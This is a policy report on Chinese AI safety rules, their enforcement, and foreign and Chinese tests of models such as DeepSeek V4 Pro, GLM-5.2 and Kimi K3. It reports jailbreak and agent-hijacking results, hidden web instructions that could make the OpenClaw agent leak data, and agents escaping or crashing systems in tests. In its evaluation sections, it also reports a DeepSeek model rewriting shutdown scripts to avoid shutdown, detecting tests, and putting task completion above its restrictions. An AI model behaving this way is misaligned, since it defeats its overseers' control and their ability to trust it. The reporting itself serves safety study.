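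TC260 published a 90-page technical report on AI agents in 2026. It identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

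In June 2026 China released seven national standards on how AI agents identify themselves and connect to each other and to tools. Etnet reports that the market regulator plans to make the standards on identity codes mandatory at a suitable time. These codes could help investigators trace an agent that had carried out an attack, provided the agent kept its code.

The most important step came in July, when the national standards administration ordered a mandatory standard called *Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求). The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees it, and the lead drafters are the state-owned carrier China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The announcement lists the dangers as leaked information, out-of-control permissions, misused tools and departures from the user's intention. It says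 the standard should turn general safety limits into testable requirements and give regulators a legal basis for deciding market access.

A mandatory standard with a test would be a real advance on the framework, and it could fit into the existing filing system fairly easily.

### Previews of binding rules, or signals?

Sheehan and Singer argue that the frameworks foreshadow binding standards. They say China tends to turn such guidance into standards and rules much faster than the United States does. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI content, were in force by September 2025. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

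Labelling is a weak precedent for catastrophic risk, though, because regulators had decided to require labels before the first framework existed. The deep synthesis rules already required them in 2023, and the later standards specified how companies should comply.

The alternative view is that the frameworks are mainly signals to foreign governments or Chinese companies. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited Framework 3.0 the day after it came out, when asked about American warnings of AI catastrophe. Xi was due to visit the United States later that month. Geopolitechs sees the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while it is in no hurry to issue new binding law.

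Sheehan and Singer concluded that, on balance, the second version was not written for foreigners. They noted that TC260 released it at a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week, and that the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Their evidence about the audience is fairly convincing. But a document for Chinese readers can still be a signal, for instance to companies about what officials may care about later, so the better test is whether individual items in it became duties.

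| Framework item | What followed | Duty for developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weapons data out of training | The standard for generative AI services checks training data for illegal and unhealthy content | No |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | The May 2026 policy on interrupting agents, then the order for a mandatory standard | Perhaps, for agents offered to the public |
| Humans keep the final decision | The May 2026 policy gives users the final say over agents | Perhaps, for agents offered to the public |
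| Grade risks by intelligence, use and scale | A call for drafters in 2025 and a grading appendix in Framework 3.0 | None so far |
| Study norms for catastrophic risk | Too recent to judge | No |

So far, the evidence on weapons favors the signal view. TC260 had about seven months between the first framework and the final standard for generative AI services, but the standard contains no weapons test. Slow procedure is a weak explanation, because China had binding rules on chatbots less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. CNA notes that companies held back their products for part of that time while the CAC finished the rules. Weapons tests do need scarcer expertise, and a regulator may have good reason not to publish the questions, but it could still require the tests and keep the questions secret.

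The view that the framework previews later rules looks stronger for loss of control. The idea that people should be able to interrupt and overrule an AI went from Framework 2.0 to a government policy in eight months, and to an order for a mandatory standard two months later. This is the sequence Sheehan and Singer predicted, although nobody can be sure that the framework caused it, because agents spread quickly in early 2026 and would have worried regulators anyway.

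The planned standard is also limited to agents offered to the public, whereas the escapes that Wang Lihong described happened during safety evaluations. As announced, the standard would not cover a Chinese laboratory whose unreleased model escaped in the same way, just as the Interim Measures do not cover research or in-house use. Extending the final text to testing and internal use would close part of that gap for agents.

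## What evidence is there that the rules are enforced?

Chinese regulators often enforce their AI rules, sometimes against the country's largest internet companies. The public cases concern missing filings and labels, pornography, false information, privacy and poor cybersecurity. None appears to concern a model that could help with weapons or a major cyberattack, or one that had escaped human control.

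Some kinds of evidence prove much more than others. A notice that names a company, its violation and the sanction shows that officials will enforce a particular duty. If the notice leaves out the company's name, outsiders can't check the facts. Totals from an enforcement campaign prove that officials were busy, but give little indication of which dangers they were looking for. A public warning proves only that officials were worried about something.

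### What officials can do to a company

Article 21 of the Interim Measures lets officials warn a company or suspend its service, but the Measures don't provide for fines. To fine a chatbot company, officials must find a violation of another law or rule. Article 21 cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.

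The Cybersecurity Law's top fine for operators of critical infrastructure is 10 million yuan, less than a tenth of the EU's maximum for a developer of general-purpose models. China's privacy law allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover. In 2022, regulators fined DiDi US$1.2 billion, about 800 times the Cybersecurity Law's current maximum. On paper, a large developer therefore risks a far larger fine for mishandling personal data than for launching a model without a security assessment.

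The rules on recommendation algorithms carry a much smaller fine. A company that doesn't explain publicly how its algorithm works and then refuses to correct this can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025. Mondaq knew of no case in which officials had imposed this fine.

Criminal charges are possible too. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI chat service, was facing prosecution over pornographic content that the AI had generated. Most large companies, though, probably have more to fear from suspension, since a popular service would soon lose more than 10 million yuan by going offline.

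### What the campaign totals show

The CAC does much of its AI enforcement through campaigns, in which its local offices and the big platforms spend a few months looking for problems on a published list. It launched one against AI misuse in April 2025. China Daily's *China announces nationwide campaign against AI misuse* reports that the first phase targeted, among others, services that had skipped filing or registration and people who cloned faces or voices without consent. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) also lists missing labels as grounds for action.

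The 2026 campaign covered 14 problems, which HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists. Seven of them concerned how companies run AI services:

- missing filings or registrations
- weak safety and content filters
- unsafe training data
- data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change a model's answers
- missing labels
- the use of AI for illegal activities
- poor safety management of open-source models

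The other seven concerned content, such as false information, impersonation, harm to minors and "digital swill". Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes "digital swill" as low-grade AI material with muddled logic and harmful values.

| Phase | AI products dealt with | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase, to 20 June | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 | Xinhua |
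| 2026, first phase, to 6 July | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| 2026, second phase, to 2 September | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

"Dealt with" translates 处置, which can mean anything from an order to fix a fault to removal from the market. The CAC hasn't broken the totals down by violation or sanction, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 14,000 products were removed or how many lacked a filing.

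Many of these products were probably very small. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that platforms in Shanghai, including the social network Xiaohongshu and the video platform Bilibili, had taken down about 2,700 AI agents by mid-June 2025. If the national total counted agents in the same way, these made up about three-quarters of it. Their removal may not have affected any developer of large models.

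Platforms also carry out much of the enforcement. In Shanghai, they removed more than 1.74 million posts and penalised over 4,200 accounts in about a month of the AI cleanup's second phase, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). This is mostly moderation of what users post, so it is little evidence of whether officials supervise the companies that build the models.

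The item on open-source models comes closest to a frontier concern, since anyone can alter an open model once it is published. In its results for that phase, the CAC reported the removal of nine open-source datasets, but it did not report the removal of any open model or describe what the datasets contained.

### Individual cases

Individual cases are better evidence than totals because they show which duty a company broke. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published ten cases with the companies' names removed, two of which concerned AI services. Lawyers and the press have made other cases public. Etnet, for instance, reported the CAC's action against three ByteDance products in April 2026. One of the few political cases involved users rather than a company. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC accused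 several accounts of misleading the public and damaging the military's image.

| Date made public | Target | Violation | Sanction | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (date of action) | Lingxiang Zhiwen AI and another website, Chongqing | No security assessment or filing | Summons, order to stop the service | Missing filing | Mondaq |
| June 2025 (date of action) | Zhumengdao, a companion app, Shanghai | Vulgar output from virtual characters | Summons, order to correct | Sexual content | Mondaq |
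| 28 April 2026 | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | Inadequate labels on AI content | Summons, order to correct, warning, discipline for those responsible | Fraud and deception | Etnet |
| 9 June 2026 | Several online accounts | False military information made with AI | Penalties for the accounts | Political content | Jiang |
| 15 September 2026 | A Sichuan company's mini-program | No labels, no proper security assessment | Removal from service | Missing filing steps, deception | Cyberspace Administration of China |
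| 15 September 2026 | Two websites run by a Jiangsu company | No security assessment | Order to correct, warning, discipline for those responsible | Missing filing steps | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| 15 September 2026 | A Chongqing property company | Over 5,000 face records collected without consent | Order to correct, warning, fine | Privacy | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| 15 September 2026 | A Henan hospital | 700 security holes left open | Order to correct, warning, fines for the hospital and a manager | Cybersecurity | Cyberspace Administration of China |

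Six of the eight September cases that did not concern AI services ended in fines. Neither of the two AI cases did, although officials took one of the products offline. The CAC chose the cases as typical examples, presumably to warn other companies, so the mix doesn't show how common each violation is.

In both AI cases, the CAC said the missing assessment had created a "content security risk" (内容安全风险). The Jiangsu company's websites were an "API relay", which passes users' questions to several other companies' models. The notice does not cover which models people could reach this way or whether the filters still worked, both of which a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would want to know.

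The hospital case gives the most reason to hope that Chinese regulators could enforce frontier safety. Officials found that a weak password exposed patients' records and ordered the hospital to fix its systems. When they returned, they found that the licences for its firewall and other security tools had expired, and that 73 of the 700 vulnerabilities were high-risk and exploitable. They fined the hospital, although the notice mentions no leak. Local officials can therefore run a technical check, order a repair, test again and penalise a risk before it causes harm. A frontier regulator would need to do the same with AI models, which are much harder to test than firewalls.

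The ByteDance case shows that officials will embarrass a national champion. It came nearly eight months after the labelling rules took effect. A commentary by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed in UDN's *中整頓AI生成亂象 剪映、貓箱、即夢AI涉違規遭約談*, called it the first time regulators had publicly named and penalised companies under those rules. But labels are easy to add and officials imposed no fine, so the case doesn't show whether they would delay an important new model over a weapons risk.

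Officials seem to choose enforcement targets by the size of a service's audience and the content it produces. Yin and colleagues advise that the CAC is particularly likely to take down an unfiled service if it has many users or produces illegal content. A very capable model with few users and no illegal output would attract little attention on either ground.

### App stores and courts

App stores are a useful checkpoint because most ordinary users have to go through one. Yin and colleagues write that the stores must now verify compliance before they list a service. Huawei has added a special review of filings and labels to its store, and the CAC says Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo also spot-check apps already listed. Beijing's internet regulator reported removing a batch of AI apps during the 2026 campaign, but the CAC's summary doesn't name them.

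An app store can easily check whether an app has a filing number, but it can't tell from the number whether the model can explain how to make a nerve agent. The store also has no control over model weights that people download from elsewhere.

The court cases in Mondaq's review deal with private rights:

- One court found that a face-swapping app had infringed copyright by offering a woman's or man's own short video as a template to paying members.
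- The Beijing Internet Court held an online shop liable for advertising books with an AI voice very close to that of the person in the video.
- In a dispute over images of the superhero Ultraman, a court held a Hangzhou company liable for helping users infringe copyright, although it treated the company's model as a neutral tool.

In a fourth case, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI platform had failed in its duty of care, partly because it hadn't labelled its output, warned users of risks or set up a way to complain, and ordered it to pay compensation. Private lawsuits can therefore give duties in the AI rules some force even when officials do nothing. But these lawsuits require a victim, so nobody could sue over a model that could help make a pathogen until someone had used the model to cause harm.

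### The nearest thing to a dangerous-capability case

The CAC's July 2026 summary mentions that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, had been identifying and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. This is the closest the public enforcement material comes to addressing a dangerous capability.

The CAC names MiniMax as an example of a company that had tightened its controls, so the mention isn't a penalty. Most malware is also a matter for ordinary police and falls far short of a catastrophe. Still, a filter that stops someone from writing a simple virus may also stop a less skilled attacker from writing something worse, and the mention suggests that officials want companies to have such a filter. We don't know what would happen to a company without one.

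According to the same summary, the developer Zhipu checks for conversations in which a user's intention changes over several turns. The CAC presents these checks as content moderation, but they could also help catch requests about weapons, because people who want dangerous instructions often work up to them gradually.

### The OpenClaw warnings

Officials moved much faster when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026. AI Safety in China reports that on 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March the national computer emergency response team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and that the agent might misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that warned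 of misinformation.

WeChat users forwarded one newspaper report about these warnings more than 100,000 times. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely, and an industry alliance began security tests of the cloud companies that host it.

The OpenClaw episode is evidence that Chinese agencies can spot a technical danger within weeks and explain it to millions of people, but not that they enforce the rules. The agencies advised people how to use OpenClaw, and AI Safety in China reports no penalty, removal or order to any company. The warnings created no rules that a cloud company could break by ignoring the advice.

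Lists of planned inspections are also limited evidence of enforcement. MLex's *China's enforcement list for industrial, tech sectors highlights AI, cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the industry ministry's enforcement priorities include checking whether generative AI providers meet their core safety obligations, but it gives no inspection results.

### What stays out of sight

Much of what the CAC does to AI companies never produces a public decision. Lawyers described in 2024 how officials hold back filings and ask companies to retune their models. The public sees nothing until the service appears in an announcement, and a company that gives up never appears in one.

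There is some evidence from the 2026 campaign that regulators put informal pressure on services that were already open. Guangdong's regulator met with the main platforms and told the operators of several apps individually what to correct. Zhejiang's regulator examined how well models filtered their output and how safe their training data was, and asked for repeated regression tests, which check that a repair still works after later changes. Later in the campaign, it gave important platforms separate compliance advice under the slogan "one company, one policy". Zhejiang's checks were real technical supervision, but the CAC has published neither the companies' names nor the test results, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the tests went beyond content and data.

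Incident reports are similarly hard to see. TC260's non-binding guide to emergencies tells providers to notify the authorities immediately of certain serious incidents, such as grave violations of core socialist values or large data leaks. The triggers include five occurrences within 24 hours and more than 10,000 affected users. Because these reports go to officials, a lack of public reports doesn't prove that there were no incidents.

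Published test results also leave gaps. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state testing body that anonymises its results, had a broad set of tests in 2024. Its published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, according to AI Safety in China, though it may have run other tests without publishing the results.

### Does quiet pressure before launch count?

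Some of the best evidence for quiet pressure comes from the duty to explain algorithms, the one for which Mondaq found no penalties. Officials made this duty a priority in a campaign that began in late 2024. In August 2025, under the guidance of Beijing's internet regulator, several companies published explanations of how their recommendation systems work. The short-video app Douyin and the delivery company Meituan have pages with diagrams and formulas. Officials got these results without a known fine, so a count of penalties would miss them.

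Enforcement against dangerous capabilities could also happen out of public view. A developer with a new model wants to launch before its rivals, so a delay of a few weeks may cost it more than any fine under the Interim Measures. Officials who can impose that delay don't need to publish a penalty, and they would have good reasons to keep quiet about a Chinese model that had helped a tester with a nerve agent. If so, foreign observers who look only at public cases will underestimate the system.

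Nobody outside can verify enforcement that happens in private. Anyone can read the explanations that companies published under the algorithm rules, but a weapons test that ended in a private phone call leaves no public record. That would not satisfy the food agreement or *Schrems*, and a judge who accepted secret enforcement on trust would have to accept the same claim from every other government.

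A simple calculation shows how much the lack of public cases should matter. Suppose a judge starts out thinking it equally likely that officials do or don't hold back models over weapons risks. Let *q* be the probability that, if they do, no such case would have become public by now. If they don't, there is no case to find. After finding none, the judge should put the probability of quiet enforcement at

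*q* / (1 + *q*).

Suppose the probability that the rules are enforced starts at 50%, and let *q* be the chance of finding no cases even if they are enforced. If the CAC keeps almost everything secret and *q* is 0.8, finding no cases lowers the probability to 44%. If cases usually leak and *q* is 0.2, the probability falls to 17%. Finding no cases can't raise the probability above 50%, however secretive the CAC is.

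Any delays over weapons risks could well stay hidden, since the CAC doesn't publish its reasons for holding back filings and weapons are a more sensitive subject than labels. But lawyers and other insiders described the pre-launch tests in some detail in 2024, and some of them would probably have heard if officials had also been delaying models over weapons. Their accounts are the best evidence of quiet pressure, and they suggest that it concerns content.

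The pressure could also weaken without notice. Singer and Sheehan argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Chinese AI policy has alternated between control and growth as the leadership's view of China's technology and economy has changed. If officials eased their demands during a push for growth, foreign observers might not find out for months.

Several independent accounts agree that China enforces content requirements before launch, so it is reasonable to accept this for now. Enforcement on dangerous capabilities is unproven, but it would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't happen.

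### Records that would settle the matter

The CAC or the companies probably already hold most of the records that a judge would need:

- **Filing histories.** These would include officials' reasons for sending models back. A single well-documented delay over weapons or cyberattacks would be worth more to a judge than another million deleted posts.
- **Tests that found nothing.** If officials have tested 50 models for help with pathogens and all 50 passed, there would be no penalties to report. The judge would need the number of models tested, the methods and the results.
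- **A breakdown of the campaign totals.** The 14,000 products should come with a count for each violation and each sanction, including how many went back online.
- **Informal instructions.** A log should show what officials told a company to change, by when, and whether anyone tested the model again.
- **Full penalty decisions.** These should identify the model and its version, the evidence and the article of law, at least for serious cases.
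- **Incident reports.** The judge would look for any that involved weapons, cyberattacks or an agent that ignored its instructions, and for what officials did next.

Some of this material would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the CAC could instead let a small group of foreign inspectors read selected files in confidence, as with inspections under the food agreement. The inspectors should choose the files themselves, because the CAC would pick its best ones. They should also be able to question the developers, whose own records of rejected versions and requested changes would be hard to invent afterwards.

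## What do tests of Chinese models show about dangerous abilities and safeguards?

Foreign observers can't read the CAC's filing records, but they can test many Chinese models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish the weights of some of their models. All four also offer chatbots to the public in mainland China, so those services fall under the filing rules.

In tests published since mid-2025, these companies' models trailed the best American ones at cyberattacks, usually by less than a year, and refused fewer dangerous requests. Evaluators have published much less about biology and chemistry, and their few results on loss of control are hard to interpret.

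### American tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai

CAISI, the American testing body, published the first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks. Some tests used a common jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

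The 94% is a poor result, but it doesn't measure whether a model would help someone cause a catastrophe. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds among the requests that a DeepSeek model complied with in CAISI's tests.

CAISI (2026) tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested about two months. On hard hacking puzzles, it scored an estimated 32%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI reported only on abilities this time, so the results don't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weak refusals of 2025.

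CAISI tested safeguards in more detail in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added a public jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but had no openly malicious wording. GLM-5.2 refused none of these.

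Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6% chance of refusing none out of ten, assuming the tasks are independent. So the result makes it very unlikely that GLM-5.2 usually refuses this work, but it might occasionally.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave long, wrong answers would look dangerous on this test. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, and it withstood tailored attacks for longer than other open models, though not for as long as the closed American models.

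### A harsher result for the same model

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2's abilities on both kinds of task only a few months behind those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

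SaferAI and CAISI agree that GLM-5.2 will do offensive technical work if the request doesn't describe it as a crime. Their results on cyber refusals appear to conflict, probably because of how the requests were worded, since all 30 of CAISI's stated a malicious purpose. The biology results are harder to reconcile. SaferAI's "dual-use" tasks also have legitimate uses, so GLM-5.2 may have treated them as less harmful than CAISI's sensitive questions.

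A third evaluator, the private firm Irregular, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported strong skills in memory corruption, custom exploits and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Defenders need these skills too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests for help. A club that demanded the highest possible refusal rate would make that sort of work harder.

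### British tests and Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 narrow cyber tasks and put them four to seven months behind closed models, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The gap was larger on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in a row. UK AISI concluded that defenders had only a short time to prepare before people could get today's frontier cyber abilities without the safeguards of closed models.

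Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, before the planned release of its weights, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

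The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier testing, only four publicly released closed models had completed it. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

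The network had no active defenders, and K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms. That probably made the attack much easier. In 2025, Chinese researchers found that none of seven frontier models could get past real defences such as web application firewalls, according to AI Safety in China. However, those models were much older than K3.

K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint test. It was therefore weak at the hardest tasks because it lacked skill, not because it refused them, and a more skilled successor with the same safeguards would be more dangerous.

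Small differences between these reports shouldn't carry much weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own July assessment and 24% in the joint one two weeks later.

### What Chinese testers found

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also found serious weaknesses. According to ChinAI (2026), Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, CAICT released results in July 2025 for 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

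The rates behind those grades are worrying. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

CAICT's results support CAISI's finding from the same year that Chinese models resisted attacks poorly, and CAICT is a Chinese state body with little reason to make Chinese companies look bad. But CAICT left weapons out of the report, even though its president had spoken publicly about the importance of the subject. It also observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. In a joint test with the fintech company Ant Group, it found sensitive categories in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes and called this a new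 kind of "content security risk".

Companies sign up to have their models assessed in CAICT's 2026 tests in June and July, and can receive certificates. A developer that expected a bad result could choose not to sign up.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The first edition covered 15 developers and gave models a Risk Index for each hazard. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index recorded rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined, which doesn't fit a steady rise in risk from Chinese models.

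The edition for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. In July Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may account for some of that rise, so the method needs checking before the August figures and the earlier ones are treated as a single trend.

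Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, is the broadest assessment of a single Chinese model. Concordia tested the model on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, both with and without guardrails. It found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, the model beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. Its dangerous abilities were below those of both the best closed and the best open models on all five hazards.

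The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The model rewrote shutdown scripts to prevent its own shutdown in 40% of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia advises caution about such results because the model often showed signs of detecting the test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may treat the test as a puzzle to beat. The 40% figure is therefore good evidence that the behaviour can occur, but a poor estimate of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

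Another Chinese company, Fangcun AI, assessed the later DeepSeek 4.1 and found that it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the model also matched or nearly matched leading closed models in several areas of safety.

| Evaluator | Model and date of results | Compared with | Safeguards | Main limit |
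|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, via ChinAI and AI Safety in China | 15 coding models, July 2025 | Each other | Rejected under 40% of advanced prompt attacks | Most results anonymised |
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak | Models now old |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | No results | Abilities only |
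| CAISI | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, three Opus models, other Chinese models | Refused none of 10 exploit tasks | Z.ai's own service not tested |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, leading American models | Did not stop attempted attacks | Cyber only, few tests |
| SaferAI, via The Next Web | GLM-5.2, August 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | Refused no task | Opus 4.7's refusals left the cyber comparison incomplete |
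| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, November 2026 | Its predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol | Fell 40 to 65 points under attack | Model often recognised tests |

### Why the same model can behave differently

A company that hosts a model can use software to screen each request before the model sees it and each answer before the user does. It can also keep logs and suspend people who repeatedly ask for dangerous help. Someone who downloads the model's weights gets none of these protections, only the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and can weaken those with further training.

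CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without added filters, because a person hosting the model would normally run it that way. It tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' filters on, as the public gets them. This is a fair way to test what a criminal can get today, but a less fair way to compare how well the companies trained their models, because only the American models had added filters.

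CAISI did not remove any model's trained refusals, so its results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts. A determined attacker with the weights could probably do more.

Chinese officials try the finished service through test accounts. They could therefore find that a chatbot refuses every dangerous question, while testers abroad who download the same model find that it answers many of them, and both findings would be correct.

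### Who has an interest in the results

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its political superiors want American models to outcompete foreign ones. When CAISI published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CNAS cites CAISI's reports alongside complaints that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers.

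A US government plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results in July 2026, weeks after officials had reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. Counting published failures would therefore give a skewed picture of which country's models are safer.

Like Chinese regulators, CAISI mixes political content with safety. It measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points and reported scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. A foreign assessor of catastrophic risk should leave out these scores, just as they would leave out China's own content rules.

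The other evaluators have interests too. CAICT serves a ministry that promotes the industry, and it needs companies to keep signing up for its tests. DeepSeek paid Concordia for the V4 Pro assessment, though Concordia says that they agreed the fee in advance, regardless of the results, and that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. Fangcun sells AI safety services. Clark, who publicised the British findings, co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open models.

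Findings that go against an evaluator's interest deserve the most weight. For example, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and Concordia disclosed that its client's model had sabotaged shutdown scripts.

The European Union may soon provide more test results. In October 2026, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that the EU's Joint Research Centre was evaluating Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones on its own computers, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing several. Neither had released results by then.

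### What the developers publish

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for a specific model. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for 31 releases (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

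The count treats a small variant the same as a flagship, so 3.6% probably exaggerates the problem at the frontier. The firm's narrower finding, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. Concordia has since assessed one DeepSeek model in all three areas, but if the "0813" in the model's name refers to 13 August, the assessment came out 15 weeks after that version. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies, several of which have published safety reports with major launches.

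Companies could be testing in private, and some do not answer outsiders' questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's survey for its July 2026 safety index, but neither did xAI or Mistral. The institute campaigns for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, which may discourage some companies from responding.

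Chinese laboratories do report some misbehaviour in their technical papers. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, found accounts of agents exploiting network access that their test environments already allowed and, in some cases, crashing internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems. Colville doubts that a Chinese laboratory would tell the public if this happened.

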